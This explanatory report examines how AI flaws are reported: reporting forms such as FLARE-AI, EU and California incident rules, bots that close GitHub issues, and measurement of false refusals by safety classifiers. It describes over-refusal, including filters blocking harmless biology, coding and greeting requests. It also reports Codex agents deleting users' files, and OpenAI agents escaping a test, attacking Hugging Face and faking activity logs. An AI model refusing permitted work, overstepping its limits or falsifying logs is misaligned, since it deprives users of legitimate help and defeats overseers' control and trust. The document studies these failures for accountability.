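Longpre and colleagues define four terms. The broadest, "flaw", means a set of conditions or behaviors that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit policy" about safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. An "incident" is a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" both mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers usually say "hazard", and security professionals say "vulnerability".

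The July deletions were incidents because users lost files. Codex's tendency to delete folders without checking their location was a flaw throughout, and it was a hazard even before anyone lost files.

An over-refusal can also be a flaw under this definition. For example, a classifier that blocks a patch for a known security problem violates Anthropic's policy of allowing such work. The definition also includes implicit policies, such as the expectation that a coding assistant should be able to answer "hello!"

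The definition works less well for refusals that a developer intends. A biologist who complained about Fable 5's original, deliberately broad filter would have been objecting to the policy, not reporting a violation of it. The definition therefore covers a safeguard that makes mistakes but not one that is too broad by design.

The AI evaluator Transluce has a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* for problems it finds in its own tests. The policy separates security vulnerabilities, which malicious people must be able to exploit, from behavioral flaws, which include behavior that makes a system less reliable or trustworthy. A false refusal would count as a behavioral flaw because it makes a system less reliable but gives malicious people nothing to exploit.

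### Two reports and 12 forms

Suppose one user wants to report that a coding assistant blocked a harmless request as a cybersecurity risk, and another that an agent deleted their files by accident. Judging by the scopes and descriptions in the survey, and assuming that each company's form concerns its own product, they would have these options:

| Reporting system | Blocked coding request | Deleted files |
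|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security form | No | Only if a security flaw was involved |
| Google's AI bounty form | No | Only if an attack was involved |
| OpenAI's security form | No | Only if a security flaw was involved |
| OpenAI's content form | Doubtful, because it is for objectionable content | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| CERT Coordination Center | No | Only if a security flaw was involved |
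| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | No | Only as a cybersecurity incident |
| MITRE ATLAS | Unlikely | Unlikely without an attacker |
| 0DIN | Doubtful | Possibly |
| AVID | Probably, as a performance failure | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Unlikely without harm and press coverage | Yes, if the press covered it |
| AIAAIC | Possibly, as a controversy | Yes |
| OECD framework | No public form | No public form |

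Only AVID would probably accept a report of the blocked request. AVID, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC would be the best places to report the deletion. But the survey found no process at any of the three for sharing reports with affected companies or coordinating a response, so reports filed there may not reach the people who could fix the problem.

The survey leaves out GitHub trackers and commands such as /feedback, which accept reports of false refusals. It covers OpenAI's Bugcrowd form as of September 2025, before the company publicly launched its bounty for harmful actions by agents.

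Incident databases also record only a small fraction of failures. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed an incident numbered 1697. Claude Code's tracker received more than 1,697 reports in a typical week in March. The database covers a much wider range of events, though. Incident 1697, for example, concerns a former police officer in California who reportedly used a license plate reader system to track a woman and her partners.

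The OECD's monitor classified the July deletions as an incident because the harm was "realized and significant". A blocked coding request would usually fail that test because the user may lose only a few minutes, so even thousands of blocked requests might never appear in the monitor.

### How FLARE-AI's form works

FLARE-AI accepts reports of all flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents, so both users could use it. Its form has eight steps and up to 30 fields, only six of which are required.

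The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form refers the person to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report. The other two answers determine whether the report is classed as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The deleted files would probably count as a real-world incident and the blocked request as a hazard.

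The word "hazard" fits a blocked request when frustration leads people to turn off a safeguard, as happened with Codex's sandbox.

Next, the reporter identifies the AI system and can add contact details. Later questions depend on earlier answers, so neither user would have to answer questions about attackers. The reporter selects the kinds of harm before describing what happened. They can add steps to reproduce the problem, figures on how reliably it recurs, supporting files and a session ID. For a false block, the session ID may be the most useful detail.

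The form also shows the developer's terms of service and usage policy to help the reporter identify a possible violation. These documents are less helpful for reporting a false refusal, because they mostly list what users may not do. Some researchers suggested a field for what the system should have done, which would suit false refusals better.

The academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted also said that a problem such as sycophancy can seem minor for one person but be serious across a society. FLARE-AI therefore asks for two severity ratings. The same reasoning applies to false refusals. At the hypothetical service described earlier, which wrongly blocks about 10,000 requests a day, users would lose about 1,670 hours a day if each block delayed them by ten minutes. However, a person reporting one block cannot know how many others there were.

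In the last step, FLARE-AI produces a file in JSON-LD, a format that lets software read each field and link it to related information. A developer could then group reports by model version without retyping them. The reporter can download the file and send it themselves, and FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default. They can also choose from a list of recipients, with the most relevant ones already selected. For a report about the deleted files, these would probably include OpenAI and the incident databases.

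### Early evidence and adoption

Security researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had already found. They had trouble with some terms, wanted an "unknown" option for questions they couldn't answer, and needed somewhere to explain the files they uploaded. Longpre and colleagues fixed these problems but didn't test whether people submit more reports through FLARE-AI or whether developers fix flaws sooner. They acknowledge that most of the organizations they consulted were in North America and Europe.

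The form launched on July 1, 2026. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) called it a demo and said only a few organizations were receiving reports directly. At launch, most people would therefore still have had to send the finished file themselves. The form saves them from writing a new report for each recipient, but it doesn't require recipients to act.

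More reports could also create more work for the people who read them. In *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, Knight (2026) raised the concern that minor reports could flood the system. Security researchers consulted on the design expected many near-identical reports with slightly different prompts. They suggested using software to compare the reports by meaning, much as Claude Code's tracker already does.

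Knight also covered a US House bill that would create a standard for reporting AI flaws and a national database, both under the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Antipov (2026) reported in *Linux Foundation представила SAFE* that the Linux Foundation introduced SAFE, a platform for sharing AI incidents and near misses, in August. These projects could add to the fragmentation that FLARE-AI is meant to reduce unless they can exchange reports.

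### The EU's rules on serious incidents

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The European Commission (2025) pointed to the Act's definition of a serious incident in draft guidance on high-risk AI systems. It covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to:

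- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet this duty. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they can also comply in other ways, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026.

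Developers who sign the code commit to searching for serious incidents in sources such as news reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, so they can't ignore an incident just because the victim posted about it on X instead of filling in a form. They must also help users and other outsiders report incidents by telling them about any direct channels to the company or the authorities.

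The developer's own report must give the dates, the harm, the people affected and the events that led to the harm. It must also analyze the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. According to ALLAI (2025), an analysis of the code, developers must report incidents such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure even if they only reasonably suspect that their model was the cause.

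Under-refusals can meet the EU's threshold. If ChatGPT praised a person for stopping their medication and they then became seriously ill, the reply could have contributed to serious harm to their health. The loss of a company's production database might count as serious harm to property, although the definition sets no minimum sum. The loss of a folder that its owner quickly restored from a backup probably would not count.

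An over-refusal could meet the threshold only in unusual cases. For example, a person could die after a model refused to explain how to stop severe bleeding. A filter that blocked people because of their ethnicity might breach laws against discrimination. But a blocked coding request would not normally qualify, however many people had the same problem.

Another part of the code could help regulators recognize over-refusals. Before releasing a model, the developer gives the AI Office a report that includes the topics it intends the model to refuse. User complaints about refusals on other topics would give the AI Office evidence that the model was not working as intended. The code also treats near misses as a possible reason to update this report.

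### California's much higher threshold

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

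- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has become real;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This excludes tests designed to provoke such behavior.

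A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

The law counts intangible property, so lost data could contribute to the $1 billion threshold. But if each victim's files were worth $10,000, more than 100,000 people would have to lose them in one incident to exceed it. The July deletions were far below that. The deletion would also have to involve one of the listed kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack or theft, and deleting files because of a mistaken path is neither.

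An over-refusal would almost never qualify, even if someone died, because declining a harmless request is not one of the listed kinds of conduct. A model that refuses an order to stop and causes an injury might be an exception, since that could count as loss of control, but few people would call it overcaution.

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents too, through a confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. They must explain why the event qualifies, which someone with a blocked request could not do. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. Reports are exempt from California's public records law, so other users can't look them up and add evidence as they can on GitHub. The state will publish only anonymized totals, in yearly reports. The first is due January 1, 2027, according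 to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### A test of both systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack. At a hearing in August, a California official said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

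The decision shows how much depends on actual harm, which three of the law's four categories require. The fourth covers deception without requiring harm, and the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, but it applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

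OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the attack. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Act required a report in this case but might not in future ones. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September, recommends that both the EU and US states require reports of near misses. It also recommends that developers plan repairs and that regulators check that developers make them.

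These changes would help with under-refusals. If a model tried to delete a company's database and a sandbox stopped it, a rule on near misses could require a report before a similar attempt succeeded. Regulators would have to define "near miss" narrowly, or every blocked command might count as one.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting to cover smaller models and agents as well. Matias and Zhang cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Public trackers could supply some of these reports, because anyone can use them to report a problem with a model of any size.

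None of these proposals would make an ordinary false refusal reportable. SB 53 has one provision with no harm threshold, which requires developers releasing a new frontier model to publish a way for people to contact them. A programmer whose request was blocked could use that contact, but the law doesn't require the developer to reply.

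## What is lost when reports are closed automatically

Public trackers accept reports of false refusals, which most official channels exclude, but a script may close such a report within days. The project can then lose the example of the failure, the count of people affected, the discussion among them, and the reporter's willingness to file again. A project can prevent some of these losses without keeping every issue open.

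GitHub keeps the text of closed issues. In GitHub's *This action closes issues where a maintainer or contributor has not responded*, a thread about a script that closes inactive issues, one user complained that closed issues don't appear in search results. Another replied that people can find them among the closed ones. Both have a point, since GitHub's issue list shows only open issues until someone changes the filter. What survives depends mostly on links and on whether people can still comment:

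| Possible loss | Closed issue is searchable and links to the main one | Closed issue has no link and nobody can comment |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Survives | Survives, but few people will find it |
| Count of people affected | Survives if someone adds up the linked reports and votes | Someone has to rebuild it by searching |
| Discussion | Old comments survive, and new ones can go to the main issue | Old comments survive, but the discussion stops |
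| Willingness to file again | Depends on how the project explains the closure | Probably falls |

*Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) recommends always linking a duplicate to the other report, because the word "duplicate" alone doesn't show readers where the rest of the evidence is. It also recommends a separate "duplicated by" link, which would let an engineer find all the duplicates from the main issue.

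In *GitHub stale bot considered harmful*, DeVault (2021) argues for leaving issues open. DeVault, who worked for a competitor of GitHub, sees an issue as a place where users can work on a problem together, adding details and workarounds even if the project's staff never reply. Claude Code users diagnosed the session-rename bug this way, without visible help from Anthropic, but users can't continue such work in an issue once it is locked.

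### What duplicate reports add

Duplicate reports take up developers' time. *The bug report duplication problem*, a study of private and open-source projects, found that analyzing and checking a report sometimes took more than 20 minutes. Maintainers interviewed for *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024) called duplicates frustrating and a waste of time, although they mentioned duplicates less often than almost any other challenge. One maintainer had received several reports of the same vulnerability, some more detailed than others.

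*Duplicate Bug Reports Considered Harmful . . . Really?* (Bettenburg, Premraj and colleagues, 2008) measured how much information duplicates add. It counted the information in each of 16,511 bug reports about Eclipse, a set of programming tools, before and after merging in their 27,838 duplicates.

| Average per main report | Main report alone | With duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Operating systems | 1.00 | 1.63 |
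| Software versions | 0.93 | 1.41 |
| Different screenshots | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Different stack traces | 0.24 | 0.53 |

A stack trace lists the functions that a program was running when it failed, so a new one can point engineers to another part of the code. Duplicates added about one new trace for every six reports, so most of them probably added none. But a project that discards every duplicate also discards the useful ones.

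Bettenburg and colleagues also trained software to predict which developer would fix a bug. When trained only on main reports, it included the right developer in its top five predictions for 51% of reports. Adding duplicates to the training data raised this to 56%, probably because they described the same faults in different words, which made each kind of fault easier to recognize.

The study shows that reports marked as duplicates are rarely identical, but it covered only one project and didn't test whether duplicates helped developers fix bugs faster. Extra material can also distract developers.

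Eclipse's developers could also choose to keep whichever report was closer to a fix, so about 31% of the main reports were newer than at least one of their duplicates. Claude Code's scripts close the newer report, even if it has better evidence. Counting only direct links to a main report would also have missed some of Eclipse's duplicates, because 1,880 links led to a report that was itself a duplicate.

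### Stale bots and the people who report

A stale bot closes issues that have had no activity for a set time. *Should I Stale or Should I Close?*, by Wessel, Steinmacher and colleagues, examined the settings of one such bot in 765 open-source projects. By default, the bot marked an issue as stale after 60 days and closed it seven days later. Maintainers had turned off automatic closing in 77 of the projects. Claude Code's script marks an issue as stale after 14 days and closes it after another 14.

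Some projects protected bug reports from the bot. Of the 157 projects with separate settings for issues, 106 exempted bugs. Only 104 of the 589 projects that used the same settings for issues and pull requests did so. Combining the two groups gives

(106 + 104) / (157 + 589) = 28%.

Wessel and colleagues concluded that projects generally exempt bug reports, but this is true only of the smaller group.

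*Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development* (Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues, 2023) studied 20 large projects for a year before and a year after each one adopted a stale bot, and compared the second year with what the earlier trend predicted. On average, the projects had 14% fewer active contributors each month and merged 24% fewer pull requests. But the pull requests they eventually merged got their first review 21% sooner.

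The bot affected newcomers most. In all 20 projects, the pull requests it labeled or closed came from people who had submitted fewer before. In 19 projects, those pull requests had also waited longer between responses, so slow reviewers may have caused much of the inactivity.

Khatoonabadi and colleagues acknowledge that other changes in the same period could explain part of the decline in contributors. The study is also only indirect evidence about people who report false blocks, because writing code for a project takes more commitment than filing an issue. But many of these people are newcomers too, like the person who joined Cursor's forum just to post about a false block.

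Some frustrated users keep reporting. *Duplicate Bug Report Detection* (2022) notes that some users file duplicates on purpose because nobody has fixed the bug. In one of Bettenburg and colleagues' examples, a user filed a duplicate more than eight months after the original report and wrote that they had raised the problem several times. Automatic closing could therefore drive some people away and make others file more often, and the weekly number of new issues would not show either effect.

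Stale bots can also help reporters. In the GitHub thread, a maintainer described using the script to bring old issues back to the team's attention a few at a time. Another participant pointed out that the bot's warning, or the user's reply to it, may prompt someone to deal with a forgotten report. Both uses work only if someone reads the notification.

### How Gradle, Pi and Next.js handle closure

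Gradle, which makes a tool for building software, introduced a stale bot in 2020 and later removed it. According to Gradle's *Triaging at Scale*, the biggest complaint was that the bot closed issues that no engineer had ever commented on. Gradle first stopped the bot from closing issues and reviewed the ones it had marked as stale. After removing the bot, the team re-examined the closed stale issues that had at least one vote and found that most were duplicates or already fixed.

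This suggests that the bot made fewer serious mistakes than its critics feared, although Gradle doesn't give the exact share. About 1,000 other issues remain closed, and Gradle assumes they are obsolete. That assumption is riskier than the result for issues with votes might suggest, because a bug that affects few people may get no votes and be less likely to have been fixed.

Gradle concluded that users minded silence more than unfixed bugs. An engineer now looks at every new issue within a week, and a comment on a closed issue puts it back in the queue. Scripts still close an issue if its author never answers a request for information. But Gradle receives only about 110 issues a month, and its open issues have still grown from about 2,200 to 3,300 over the past few years. In March, Claude Code's tracker was receiving about 80 times as many new issues as Gradle's.

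The maintainers of Pi, an open-source coding agent, use scripts to close all issues and pull requests from new contributors on arrival, then reopen the ones they want. *Building Pi With Pi* (Ronacher, 2026) reports that over 90 days the scripts closed 2,504 of 3,145 outside submissions, and maintainers later reopened 17% of those closed. The figure is 26% if it includes closed issues that were mentioned in accepted code. About a quarter of what the scripts closed was therefore useful, and Pi would have lost it if nobody had looked through the closed reports. The share was lower for pull requests, with maintainers merging 60 of the 714 that the scripts had closed.

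Reports that people have had an AI rewrite frustrate Ronacher most. They often contain confident but wrong diagnoses, which can mislead the agent that Pi's maintainers use to investigate issues. Ronacher would rather have just the command, the expected result, the actual result and the exact error. The same advice suits reports of false blocks, since the blocked text is more useful to an engineer than a theory about why the classifier flagged it.

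The maintainers of Next.js, a framework for building websites, tried closing old issues before they tried investigating them. In January 2025, when the project had 3,109 open issues, they introduced a script to close those that had been inactive for two years, later 18 months. Hernanz (2026), in *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month*, acknowledges that the script closed some reports the project should have kept. The date of an old issue didn't show whether someone had fixed the bug or nobody had revisited it.

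In August 2026, the maintainers had an AI agent investigate all 2,244 issues in the backlog. The agent read each conversation, searched for related fixes and, when necessary, tried to reproduce the bug. It then looked for evidence against its own conclusion. It could not close issues itself, so maintainers reviewed its findings and decided which to close. By September 4, the project had closed 1,462 issues, including some outside this review. The agent classed 37% of them as already fixed and 19% as duplicates. About 1,000 issues remained open.

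Users had 14 days to ask for an issue to be reopened, and the project had reopened only three by September 4. This is encouraging, but the 14 days had not yet passed for some issues, and people who had reported a bug years earlier may not have noticed that it was closed.

Each investigation took 30 minutes on average. At that rate, Claude Code's 2,000 new issues a week would take 1,000 hours, or six agents running around the clock. An AI company could probably afford that, but people would still have to review the results. Next.js has since begun letting agents close up to 25 issues a week by themselves. Before each closure, a second agent must look for reasons to keep the issue open and find none.

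The Next.js agent does not recommend closing an issue just because it failed to reproduce the bug. Anyone using a similar agent to handle reports of false blocks would need this rule even more, because a safety classifier can block a prompt once and allow it the next time.

### Why a classifier needs varied examples

One good report can be enough to fix an ordinary bug. After a user traced Claude Code's missing session names to a search that covered only the last 64 kilobytes of a file, an engineer knew what to change, and more reports of the same fault would have added little.

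Engineers usually can't correct a safety classifier's mistake by changing a single line of code. The classifier learns in training how to score each exchange, and it flags those that score above a threshold. To stop it from blocking harmless requests, engineers can raise the threshold, which also lets more harmful requests through, or retrain it with examples of what it should allow. If they add only one wrongly blocked request, the classifier may learn to allow that request and close variants but still block other harmless ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), a paper on Anthropic's filters for weapons-related requests, suggests generating targeted examples to teach classifiers where the boundary between allowed and blocked requests should be.

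Reports of false blocks are also easy to mistake for duplicates. In ordinary code, two reports of the same error often describe the same bug, but Claude Code shows much the same policy message whether the trigger was a 17,000-line blocklist or a harmless request in Polish. A script that compares these reports may match them, even though fixing one problem would not fix the other.

Several reports of the same trigger can help engineers identify it. Suppose a blocked session has ten unusual features, and only one of them caused the block. Each of the other nine has a 20% chance of appearing in another session blocked for the same reason. On average, two such sessions would share about two of the irrelevant features (9 × 0.2 = 1.8), and three would share fewer than one (9 × 0.2² = 0.36).

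An engineer who has the full session can find a trigger from one report by removing features one at a time and resending the request. But testing that session won't reveal triggers it doesn't contain. Additional reports are therefore most valuable when they come from different kinds of work.

### An example with 12 triggers

Suppose a classifier's mistakes have 12 triggers, and users file 300 reports about them. The three most common triggers account for 150, 80 and 40 reports. The other nine share the remaining 30, with three or four reports each.

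| What survives | Triggers that engineers can find | Reports those triggers account for |
|---|---|---|
| One issue, with no links to the others | 1 | At most 150 |
| One issue, with links to all the others and a count | 12, if someone reads every report | 300 |
| Only issues with at least ten votes | 3 | 270 |

If only one issue stays open, it will probably concern a common trigger. Fixing that trigger would resolve at most half of the reports, and the engineers would have no reason to expect 11 more.

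If the links survive, someone still has to follow them and read the reports. A random sample of 30 reports would almost certainly include all three common triggers, but on average only two or three of the nine rare ones. Reading all 300 at five minutes each would take 25 hours. A language model could sort them much faster if the reports included the blocked text. Anthropic may already do this with closed issues, since they remain on GitHub. The number of reports alone would be much less useful, because it would show that the problem was widespread but not that it had 12 causes.

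The result for the ten-vote rule assumes that everyone affected by a trigger votes for a single issue about it. The three common triggers then have 150, 80 and 40 votes, while the others have three or four each and lose their protection. The rule therefore preserves only a quarter of the triggers, though these account for 90% of the complaints.

Fixing the three common triggers first would be sensible, since it would help most of the people who complained. But the rare triggers may come from specialist work or less widely used languages, and the same people may run into them every day. At the reporting rate in the earlier example, where one wrongly blocked request in 1,000 leads to an issue, the nine rare triggers would account for 30,000 blocked requests.

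Projects can also lose examples before anyone files them. According to GitHub's *Detecting Duplicate Issues*, the site now suggests up to three possible matches while a user fills in a new issue. The user can continue anyway, but if they stop because they see a similar complaint, the project saves time and gets no record of the new trigger. Bettenburg and colleagues recommended encouraging users to add information to the existing report. For a false block, a form could collect the blocked request, the language and the kind of work, and attach the answers to the main issue.

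### What developers measure themselves

Besides public reports, developers have logs, private feedback and their own tests for false refusals, so a closed issue may contain nothing new to them. The measurements Anthropic has published show how much these sources can reveal.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested an early version of the filters on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude's chat product. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations. Anthropic noted that this increase was not statistically significant, so even 5,000 conversations were too few to measure it well.

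Cunningham and colleagues used far more data. For a month, they ran a newer classifier system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, meaning it judged requests without affecting the answers. It flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the figure Cunningham and colleagues report covers all queries. The two rates would be almost the same if hardly anyone asked for help with weapons, but if one query in 2,000 was harmful, every flag could have been correct.

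Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87% from the original system. This compares a refusal rate of 0.05% of queries with an earlier rate of 0.38% of conversations. In the newer paper's comparison, a version of the previous system refused 0.073% of queries, so the reduction was only about 30%. The new system may be a large improvement in other ways, but the 87% figure makes the drop in false positives look much more certain than it is.

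An overall refusal rate can also hide mistakes in one subject. The new system includes a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Cunningham and colleagues set the probe and two larger classifiers to refuse conversations in a public chatbot collection at the same 0.1% rate, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

Anthropic's system cards also include tests of harmless prompts, but these tests can miss the effects of filters. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low rates of over-refusal on subjects such as user wellbeing and bias, while Fable 5's classifiers were blocking almost all biology requests. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

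In September, Anthropic found that its newest model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. It ran that test on Mythos 5.1, which is available only to approved users and has looser safeguards than Fable 5.1, the version for everyone else. In the same system card, Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's filters still block some harmless work and are more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, but reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Customers would learn more from a test of harmless requests on Fable 5.1 with its filters on.

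Tests are most informative when they measure both compliance with malicious requests and refusal of harmless ones. On cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A developer who saw only the first result would not know that mistaken refusals had increased.

Results also depend on which requests the testers choose. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model on about 8% of the tasks in one general index. Another evaluator found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's launch figure was under 5% of sessions. All three figures can be correct because they describe different mixtures of work. In April, the greeting "hello!" triggered a false block, and few test designers would think to include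 such a message.

### How much reviewing the logs could reveal

Logs can record every block but not whether it was a mistake. A developer can find out by having people review a random sample. In the earlier example, a classifier blocks about 10,000 requests a day, and 99% of the blocks are mistakes. Reviewing 400 blocks would let the developer estimate that share to within about one percentage point. If the mistakes had the 12 triggers described above, in the same proportions, the sample would also have about a 90% chance of including at least one mistake from each of the nine rare triggers. At five minutes per block, the review would take about 33 hours, less than a week's work for one person.

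Reviewing a random sample of blocks would give better evidence than the 300 public reports, because the sample doesn't depend on who is annoyed enough to complain. A developer that did this regularly would lose few examples when a script closes duplicate issues, and would have a much better count of the people affected than the tracker could provide.

However, reviewers can't always recognize a mistake, especially in specialist work such as the blocked protein tasks. A report can explain the purpose of the work, but the developer still has to decide whether to believe the explanation.

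Reviewers applying Anthropic's rules may also count some false blocks as correct, because the company deliberately blocks some harmless requests to leave a safety margin. Users can explain the problems these blocks cause them. Anthropic asked for more feedback of this kind when it narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August.

Private feedback is a good substitute for a public example because it can include what the user was trying to do, how the failure affected them and the full conversation. A bare thumbs-down includes none of these, and ChatGPT's sycophantic update showed how badly ratings can mislead a developer who trains on them. But private feedback can't replace public discussion, because other users can't see it.

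Reviewing blocked requests doesn't reveal the harmful requests that a classifier allowed. In the same example, five of the almost 10 million requests allowed each day are harmful, so reviewers would have to read about two million to expect to find one. A second, stricter classifier could narrow the search, but it might miss the same requests as the first. To find these failures, developers depend more on paid testers and on people who can see the damage themselves, such as the Codex users whose files disappeared.
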